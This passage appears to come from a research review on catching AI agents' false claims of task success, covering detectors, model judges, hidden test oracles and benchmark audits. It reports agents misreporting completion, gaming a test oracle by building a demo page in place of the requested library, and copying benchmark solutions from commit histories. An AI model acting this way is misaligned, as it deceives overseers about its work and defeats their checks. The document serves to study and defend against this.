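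These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 when Advani randomly split the runs into training and test sets. But several models attempt each tau2-bench task, so a random split puts runs of the same task in both sets, and a detector can do well by memorizing which tasks often fail. On tasks missing from the training data, AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.85. Detectors trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, reached only 0.67 to 0.69, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss.

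Even the 0.83 may be too favourable. Advani selected the false successes by their wording but didn't filter the true successes in the same way. An agent can succeed by rightly refusing a refund, and a detector can classify such a run correctly just by detecting "I cannot". That doesn't help with the hard cases, in which a true success and a false one both end with a confident claim. Advani removed the 30 most important terms and found almost no change, but that test used the random split. A better test would include only true successes that match the completion phrases used to select the false ones.

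Advani reports that if a person reviews the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the detector finds 72% of the false successes with 50% precision, and the best judge finds 13% with 58% precision. The two precision figures are not directly comparable, because these numbers are consistent only if about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At the natural rate of 7%, the judge's precision would be only about 11%, and it would still find far fewer false successes than the detector.

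The detector's 72% recall seems to come from the random division. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that recall corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94. An AUROC of 0.83 would give about 45% recall and about 32% precision, which seems more realistic for new tasks. The detector's speed advantage is clearer, since it takes about a millisecond per run and a judge takes about four seconds.

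### What happens when a judge sees the agent's message

Advani attributes the judges' poor results to confident language, which misleads them. Among failed tau2-bench runs, three judges gave average failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure. Since all these runs had failed, the lower scores show that the judges missed many false successes, but not that the wording was the cause.

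Li tested how an agent's final message affects judges' verdicts, using patches from 21 agent configurations on 100 software issues. Each judge saw every patch in three versions: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. The third version was a placebo to test whether any extra text changes the verdict.

If the agent's message misleads judges, it should make them accept more failed patches. It had no detectable effect of this kind.

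| Judge | Change in acceptance of failed patches, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 | −4.16 to +0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 | −2.84 to +1.67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 | −1.83 to +3.51 |

The placebo changed each judge's acceptance rate by less than one percentage point. With about 820 failed patches per judge, the experiment rules out a large average effect but not one of a point or two. The judges accepted many bad patches without any message, but the rate could still have risen substantially. Li, the only author, hasn't published the code, so other researchers can't yet repeat the analysis.

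### How the correlation and the null result can both hold

Confident messages and mistaken verdicts can go together because both are more likely when a failed run looks smooth. Suppose 50 failed runs show no visible errors and another 50 look troubled. Agents end 45 of the smooth runs and 5 of the troubled ones with a confident message. A judge that ignores the message accepts 60% of the smooth runs and 20% of the troubled ones, so it tends to make more mistakes on runs that end confidently.

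| | Smooth runs | Troubled runs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident message | 45 | 5 | 27 + 1 = 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Other message | 5 | 45 | 3 + 9 = 12 of 50 (24%) |

The judge accepts runs with confident messages 32 points more often, but removing the messages would not change its decisions, as Li found for patches.

Advani's results include a similar test, since one prompt left out the agent's last message. This raised the five judges' average AUROC by only 0.03, and the score rose for four judges and fell for one. If the last message were the main problem, removing it should have helped more.

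The two studies also differ in that Advani compares claims of success with admissions of failure, while Li compares having a message with having none. An admission is useful evidence because an agent that says it couldn't finish is usually right. A claim of success is much weaker evidence if almost every agent makes one.

This could explain another of Advani's tests, in which GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of honest failures as confident claims. Each of two judges changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. The rewriting added a false claim and removed an admission of failure, and either could have changed the verdict. Advani also ran the detector on 50 such runs. The rewritten runs are false successes by definition, so the detector correctly flagged 10 and missed 40, but Advani counts the 10 flags as a sign of weakness.

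A patch judge can read the code, but a judge of a customer-service run relies on a conversation that the agent partly wrote, so messages might matter more there. Li's result is good evidence that hiding the final message won't help a patch judge much, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for other kinds of judges.

### What a detector can't see

Detectors are likely to be weakest on sincere false success. Suppose one agent builds hello.py from a correct plan, and another builds hellopy.py from a defective one. Both create a file, run it, pass every gate and write "The program is finished and all checks pass." A detector that reads only that message must give both runs the same score, no matter how much data it was trained on. Across many such pairs, its AUROC would be 0.5.

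A detector that uses the sequence of actions has the same difficulty if it records only each action's type, as Advani's AppWorld detector did. Adding file names would distinguish the two runs, but the detector would still need the request to identify the right name.

Detectors can also use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on activations from three small open models, combining those from the first step, the last few steps and the final report. On average, its AUROC was 0.086 higher than that of the best model judge. When a high classifier score prompted the agent to review its work, false completion reports fell by 40.6%.

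The false reports in that study came from tasks that the agent couldn't complete as instructed, for instance because a file was missing or a download failed. So the agent had met the obstacle before it claimed success. In the hellopy.py case, every check passes, and the classifier may have no comparable sign of trouble to find. Xu and colleagues didn't test defective plans.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similar limit for lightweight monitors that learn what healthy runs look like. A simple completion check caught all seven runs that had stopped without an answer. But on naturally occurring failures, the trained monitors ranked runs no better than chance without recalibration, and Dubey concludes that detecting a plausible wrong value requires an outside reference. For a defective plan, that reference is the request, so a judge that compares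 plans with requests can catch errors that a detector of suspicious reports can't.

### Choosing what to review

These scores are more useful for deciding what a person should look at first than for accepting or rejecting work. Let p be the chance that a claim of success is false, H the harm if nobody notices, and R the cost of a review. If a review reliably finds the error, it is worth doing when

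p × H > R.

Suppose agents claim success 1,000 times, 70 of them falsely, and a person reviews the 100 claims with the highest scores. The table uses Advani's reported recall and the lower estimate for new tasks.

| | 72% recall | 45% recall |
|---|---|---|
| False successes among the 100 reviewed | 50 | 32 |
| False successes among the other 900 | 20 | 38 |
| Harm at which reviewing the 100 is worthwhile | More than 2 reviews | More than 3 reviews |
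| Harm at which reviewing the other 900 is worthwhile | More than 45 reviews | More than 24 reviews |

At 45% recall, if a review takes ten minutes and a false success costs two hours to put right, the team should review the flagged runs and leave most of the others. If a false success costs a week, it should review everything, and the score only determines the order. A workable rule has four steps:

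1. Let ordinary code settle whatever it can, such as whether hello.py exists or the log contains a test run.
2. Estimate p for the remaining claims from labelled runs with similar scores.
3. Review the claims in order of p × H, stopping when that falls below R.
4. Review a random sample of the rest, including runs with the lowest scores.

The first step is to use a fact, when one is available, instead of a judge's opinion. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a system that let a model veto answers it considered fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones, so the researchers moved most of that decision into code.

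The labels in the second step should record whether the work met the request, not whether people liked the result, because *GAUGE* (2026) found that approval of customer-service agents had little to do with task success. The team also needs new labels when it changes the agent. When Li corrected judges' scores for a new agent version using error rates from the previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

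The random sample can reveal false successes that the score misses. If 100 randomly chosen low-scoring runs contain no false success, the true rate among such runs is probably below 3%. With enough evidence of this kind, a team may be able to skip some reviews. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that when model judges gave a test failure the most extreme scores for a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time.

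The random sample is also the only step here likely to find sincere false successes, since they may score no higher than correct work. The reviewer needs the original request to spot one.

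## Testing the finished software with an independent oracle

A reviewer who has the original request can turn it into tests and run them on the finished files. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the tests from the request and its list of acceptance criteria, without looking at the plan or the code.
2. Fix the tests before the run starts, for example by recording a digital fingerprint of the test files, so that nobody can later adjust them to suit the result.
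3. Store them where the agent can't read them.
4. Try them on solutions known to be good and on solutions known to be bad. They should accept all the good ones and reject all the bad ones.
5. Copy the delivered files into a clean folder and run the tests there.

Hiding the tests doesn't help much if the agent can still find the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The agent's folder therefore shouldn't contain later versions of the code either.

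### An oracle for urldedup.py

The urldedup request has seven acceptance criteria but doesn't specify which spelling of a duplicate to keep. The oracle has to accept either spelling unless the requester has chosen one. The addresses below omit the scheme, which is https except in test 2.

| Test | Input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import dedup from urldedup.py in a new Python process | The import works |
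| 2 | site.example/a with the scheme HTTPS, then with https | One address, in either spelling |
| 3 | Site.example/a, site.example/a | One address, in either spelling |
| 4 | site.example/A, site.example/a | Both, in that order |
| 5 | site.example/a/, site.example/a | One address, in either spelling |
| 6 | site.example/a#top, site.example/a#end | One address, in either spelling |
| 7 | site.example/b, site.example/a, site.example/b | site.example/b, site.example/a |
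| 8 | site.example/a?page=1, site.example/a?page=2 | Both, in that order |
| 9 | The agent's own test file | It exists and its tests pass |

Tests 4 and 8 check that the function doesn't remove too much. The request's list of differences to ignore doesn't include the letter case of a path or the query after the question mark.

The first bad solution to try is the obvious shortcut of removing only exact repeats, which fails tests 2, 3, 5 and 6. Deng ran the oracle for this job on similar code, which failed. A more plausible bad solution lowercases the whole address, then strips the fragment and the trailing slash. It passes every test of dedup except test 4, so an oracle without that test would accept it. Half-right solutions like this one are the most useful for finding gaps. For the arithmetic job, Deng also tried a common half-fix, Python's eval with the built-in functions removed, which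 an attacker can get around.

The oracle should be tested on at least two good solutions that differ wherever the request leaves a choice. For urldedup, one solution could keep the first spelling of a duplicate and the other could keep the last. If the oracle rejects either, it is enforcing a choice that the request left open. Deng's oracle for the shared counter may have this fault. It has 32 threads update the counter 20,000 times each, and it also searches the source code for an explicit synchronisation tool, such as a lock. The search guards against a faulty counter that passes by luck, but it could also reject a counter that is correct without such a tool.

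The known bad solutions can also check the agent's own test file. If the file still passes when the exact-match shortcut replaces the agent's code, it is too weak to catch mistakes in later changes. The request as written doesn't forbid a weak test, so the weakness is worth reporting to the requester but isn't a reason to fail the work.

### Who writes the tests, and from what

Independence comes in degrees, and more of it usually costs more.

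| Author of the tests | What the author shares with the executor | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The executing agent | The plan, the code and everything else in its context | The tests repeat its misreading |
| The same model in a fresh session | Its training | It may read an unclear sentence the same way again |
| Another model | Probably much of its training data | Some errors are common to many models |
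| A person | Only the request, if nobody shows them the plan | They may test for things they expected but never wrote down |
| Existing software | Nothing from this job | Its behaviour may differ from the request |

Existing software is very useful for building an oracle when it fits the request. Python's standard library can split an address into parts, so an oracle could use it to determine which addresses should match. But a general tool for comparing addresses might also ignore default port numbers, even though the request doesn't mention them, and an oracle that used this tool would then reject correct work.

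The table leaves out what the test's author reads, which can matter more than who the author is. Suppose a team gives W1's defective plan for the duplicates job to a much stronger model from another company and asks for a test. The model would import deduplicate from urldeduppy.py, pass in the same address twice and expect to get it back once. W1's code would pass that test. The second model's independence doesn't help here because the error was already in the plan it received. Even a weak model that read the request would probably have tried to import urldedup.py instead.

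A tester who works from the same plan as the builder can miss far more misreadings than one who reads the request independently, even when misreadings are rare. If the builder and tester read the request independently and each has a 5% chance of making the same misreading, both make it in 1 job out of 400. If both work from a plan that contains the misreading in 5% of jobs, it goes undetected in up to 1 job out of 20.

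### Passing self-tests compared with hidden tests

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how useful self-tests are. The study tested ten coding agents on building software features in 2 to 10 stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the work after each stage, but the agent never saw the result. The benchmark has 73 tasks with 263 stages in total, so the ten agents made 2,630 attempts.

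In 73.8% of attempts, the last test the agent ran for itself passed. Of those attempts, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all attempts, so a passing self-test was almost no help in predicting whether the hidden tests would pass. When the agent's last test failed, 45.2% of attempts still passed the hidden tests. The gap was similar when agents were compared on the same stage of the same task, with 52.9% passing the hidden tests after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

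When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of attempts with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-tests are least reliable then. They are right that a pass is least trustworthy in this case, but their figures suggest that the self-tests themselves hardly change.

| | Attempts that passed the hidden tests | The same, counting only attempts with a passing self-test |
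|---|---|---|
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In both rows, a passing self-test raises the chance that the work is right by only one or two percentage points. The rows differ in how likely the work was to be right before the self-test, because a stage built on broken code usually fails too. Agents overlooked the earlier failure in 94.9% of the stages that followed one.

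Testing every acceptance criterion was only a partial remedy. Three models labelled what each agent's checks covered, and a human reviewer agreed with 161 of 180 labels. Attempts whose checks exercised every criterion passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% for those that exercised only some. An agent can test a criterion and still expect the wrong answer. For urldedup, an agent might test the fragment rule but believe that site.example/a#top and site.example/a are different addresses.

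Wang and colleagues checked whether the hidden tests were to blame for such conflicts. They sampled 60 stages in which the agent had covered every criterion, its own test had passed, the previous stage (if any) had passed, and the hidden tests had failed. In 34 stages, the specification stated the first expectation that failed. That expectation followed from the specifications in 12 others and from the code the agent started with in the remaining 14, so none of the 60 failures depended on a requirement the agent could not have found. One author made these judgments, but they are still good evidence that the agents were usually at fault.

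Agents also got names wrong in this study. In 236 of the 1,304 attempts that failed the hidden tests, the test suite didn't compile. The agents caused 228 of these failures, and 61.4% of those came from interface errors such as a missing function or a wrong parameter type. About three-quarters of the missing names were in a specification that the agent had already received. The study doesn't trace any of the missing names to a written plan, so how many agents lost the name while planning is unknown.

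The final check should also cover the whole request. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 69 failed when Wang and colleagues tested the complete feature on the final code.

These tasks are probably easier for the agents than ordinary requests. A model wrote each specification from the developers' code and tests, so the specification should match the tests closely. A person who writes a request before the code and tests exist can easily leave out something the tests depend on.

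### When an agent can query the oracle

An independent oracle can be incomplete. *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 tasks in which a model must build a working web service from a written specification and a formal description of its interface. One model wrote tests from these two documents, and another removed the tests that the documents didn't support. A third model built a reference service only after this, so the first tests couldn't copy its behaviour.

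This produced 7,250 tests, or about 129 per task. The test-writing model then looked for gaps by proposing tests that the reference service failed. If the reviewing model agreed that the documents required the behaviour, the third model repaired the service. The new test was accepted once the repaired service passed it and all the earlier ones. This process added only 640 tests, but they changed the results greatly.

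| Model | Tasks passed with 7,250 tests | Tasks passed with 7,890 tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 of 56 | 16 of 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 of 56 | 10 of 56 |

About half of GPT-5.5's apparent successes, and more than two-thirds of Opus 4.7's, had faults that the original tests missed and new tests found. The new tests reduced the number of successes more than random ones would have, because each had already exposed an error in a model-written service. Many of them checked who could see or change data and whether the service kept its records consistent. Tests of stored state made up 2.4% of the original set and 19.7% of the additions.

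The reviewing model rejected 113 proposed tests, most often because they were based on too much inference from the task or asserted something the documents didn't support. Guo and colleagues give the example of deleting a record that doesn't exist. One service may return an error and another may report success, and if the documents don't specify which is correct, a fair oracle has to accept both. The reviewer was a language model, so some unfair tests may have survived.

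In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro run the full set of hidden tests while it worked. The tool returned only a pass or a failure and, for a failure, the phase in which it occurred, such as building the service or running the tests. The model solved 7 of the 56 tasks with the tool, including both of the tasks it had solved without it. If the tool had made no difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about 1 time in 16, so the tool probably helped.

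The other 49 tasks still failed. In one, after its ninth failure, the model wrote that it had tried everything it could think of and submitted the service, although it could have called the tool again. If the system had required a pass before accepting "done", this run would have stalled without being reported as done. That requirement would have needed no extra testing, because the tool's results already showed the failure.

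Letting the agent read the tests is riskier. *Building to the Test* (2026), by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, reports an experiment that is also described in a blog post, *The Check Becomes the Spec*. According to the post, the researchers asked two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for the web framework Angular. Over 18 runs, they varied how much access the agents had to an oracle of 222 browser tests.

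The agents delivered an unfinished library when they had no access, and their low scores reflected this. With access, they scored nearly full marks, but the working behaviour was in a demonstration page, and the library the researchers had asked for was unusable or missing. This had the effect of gaming the score, whether or not the agents intended to cheat.

The test design was also partly at fault, because a page that worked without the library evidently passed the tests. A test that installed the library in a new project, as a customer would, should have failed. Test 1 for urldedup serves the same purpose by importing the function from the named file in a new process. The experiment covers two agents and one kind of task, so it shows that this can happen but provides little evidence of how often.

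The two experiments suggest keeping two sets of tests. The agent can query the first set for a pass or fail result while it works. It has no access to the second set until the end, in case it has found a way to pass the first without doing the job.

### Errors in the oracle and in the test software

A wrong verdict from an oracle is easy to mistake for a false success. Let p be the share of success claims that are really false. If the oracle accepts a share m of the faulty work and rejects a share r of the correct work, the measured rate of false success is

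p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r.

With p, m and r all at 10%, the measured rate is 9% + 9% = 18%, and half of the apparent false successes are correct work. If only 1% of the claims are actually false, with m and r unchanged, the measured rate is still 10.8%, and more than nine in ten of the rejections are mistakes. An over-strict oracle therefore distorts the measured rate most for systems that rarely make false claims.

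The two false successes that Deng excluded from the early experiments were errors of this general kind. One was the misplaced file, from a run of the urldedup job. The code passed when Deng pointed the oracle at the right folder. The folder is one of the details the summary of this request doesn't specify, so the error may well have started with the summary. The other was the empty run, from the path job.

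Together they made up 40% of the false successes first recorded. Deng rechecked only the verdicts of false success, so the recheck would not have found any faulty work the oracle had accepted.

A much larger error affected the main evaluation. After a change to the shared launch script, the baseline systems, Reflexion and StateFlow, passed an unrecognised option to the agent program, which stopped in less than a second. The scripts around it hid the error and exited normally, so the test software recorded the run as "done", and the oracle then found no work. Both baselines appeared to have a false-success rate of 100%, although no language model had run.

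Deng removed the option, changed the scripts so that a normal exit by itself no longer counts as a claim, and repeated all 2,100 baseline runs.

Deng noticed the problem only because 100% looked too neat, and admits that an error producing a plausible 30% would probably have gone into the paper. StateFlow's corrected rate of 25% is also plausible enough that an error could go unnoticed, so it would be worth having someone else recheck a sample of those verdicts.

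A few trial runs with known outcomes would have exposed all three errors before the experiment began.

| Trial run | Correct verdict | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| A good solution in the expected folder | Success | An over-strict oracle or a broken test environment |
| The same solution in another folder | Success, unless the request names a folder | The misplaced file |
| A bad solution with a claim of success | False success | An oracle that accepts too much |
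| An agent that exits without writing or claiming anything | Stopped without a claim | The empty run |
| An agent program that fails to start | Invalid run, left out of the results | The rejected option |

Heavily reviewed benchmarks have problems too. Each task in SWE-bench, the original set of real software issues, has two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes after the developers' fix, and the other should pass both before and after it. This is a good check that the tests reject one known bad state and accept one known good solution. It can't show that they accept a different correct fix, because it runs only the developers' fix.

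In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the 2026 audit, at least six engineers examined each task that o3 had not reliably solved in 64 runs, and they still found unfair tests in more than half of those tasks. Three reviewers per task had evidently not been enough, perhaps because it is hard to anticipate every valid solution a test might reject. o3's repeated failures gave the second group a much better idea of where to look.

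OpenAI also found that Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. Contamination makes over-strict tests even more misleading, because a model that has memorized the developers' fix can use the exact function name a test expects, while a model that solves the problem itself may fail for choosing a different name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then audited that as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn the recommendation. The Decoder reports that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects. SWE-Bench Pro's written requirements and interface descriptions were supposed to prevent this, but they have not been enough. The 30% is a share of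 tasks, not of wrong verdicts, since an agent may still fail a broken task through its own mistakes or pass it by guessing right.

### Checking code when nobody has the expected answers

When nobody can say in advance what the right output is, or has time to work it out, one option is to generate several programs from the same request and look for inputs on which they disagree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) show how much such disagreement can prove in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

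Let A and B be two programs that a model generates independently, X a random input, and f the correct function. The *incoherence* I is the chance that the programs disagree, and the error E is the chance that one program is wrong:

I = P(A(X) ≠ B(X)) and E = P(A(X) ≠ f(X)).

If A and B disagree, at least one of them must differ from f. The chance of this is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so

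I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

Suppose a model writes ten versions of dedup, and on addresses with fragments six give one answer and four give another. Two versions picked at random, with repeats allowed, disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the error rate on these inputs is at least half that, or 24%. The actual error rate is 40% if the six are right and 60% if the four are. The bound holds in both cases, but it can't be used to tell which group is right.

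Valentin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between programs written for the same problem reveals errors. They used two sets of short Python problems and 16 models, with ten programs per problem and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement revealed 69% of the problems with errors in one set and 66% in the other. With GPT-4o, two programs revealed 33% to 40% of such problems, and fifty revealed about 82%. For the larger set, generating ten programs cost about 2 cents per problem, and generating fifty cost about 10 cents.

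Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because programs that all make the same mistake will agree. On one set, the average error was 30% overall and still 19% on problems where the programs never disagreed. The programs need to be written from the request, since the method is useless for finding a plan defect if they all come from the plan. Ten programs written from W1's plan for the duplicates job would probably agree perfectly, because all of them would look only for exact repeats.

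Valentin and colleagues say that the method produces no false alarms, but the proof assumes that each problem has exactly one correct function. A real request often allows several. For example, two correct versions of dedup could keep different spellings of a duplicate and disagree. I think such a false alarm is useful because it points to a question that the requester should answer, ideally before anyone builds the software.

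Another option is to check properties that any correct answer must have. In *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026), a model writes such properties as tests, and the system runs them on the generated code. For a sorting function, the output should have the same length as the input and contain the same items in sorted order. Lee and Huang chose this approach because the success rate of a predecessor, CodeSIM, fell by 9.3 percentage points when its model tried to predict exact outputs for extra tests. This happened even though CodeSIM kept only tests that the model had produced twice.

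A dedup function that returns its input unchanged still satisfies three obvious properties: the output is never longer than the input, every address in it comes from the input, and running the function again changes nothing. A better property compares two runs. If someone copies an address already in the list, adds a fragment to the copy and appends it to the list, the length of the output should stay the same. This catches both the unchanged list and the exact-match shortcut. But whoever writes this property has to know the fragment rule, so properties reduce the need for expected answers but still depend on the request.

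The last option is to write two specifications, one from the documentation and one from the code, and compare them. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) had GPT-4o do this in Alloy, a formal language that distinguishes conditions to check from facts to assume. They used two Python libraries, including Flipper, which lets developers switch program features on and off.

Flipper's documentation says that each feature flag has a unique name. The specification based on the documentation treated uniqueness as a condition to check, and a test derived from it created the same flag twice and expected an error. The library raised no error because its code never checks whether a name already exists. The specification based on the code also lacked this check and assumed that names were unique, so it led to no test for duplicates.

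Rashid and Malik also asked for tests directly from the documentation, without Alloy. In each of three attempts, the model produced 37 tests that exercised 68% of the code's branches, but none covered a repeated name. The formal step seems to have helped, though one finding in one library is very weak evidence. For the second library, Cerberus, the code was a better source than the documentation. The specification based on the code led to two tests of list lengths that the documentation-based specification had missed. All the tests passed.

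Flipper's behaviour is less clearly a bug than Rashid and Malik suggest. The documentation says that names are unique, but the sentence they quote doesn't say what should happen when someone reuses one. Replacing the old flag would also keep names unique, so the expected error may be a requirement that the model added. Rashid and Malik had not yet reported the problem to Flipper's maintainers, who are best placed to say what the documentation means.
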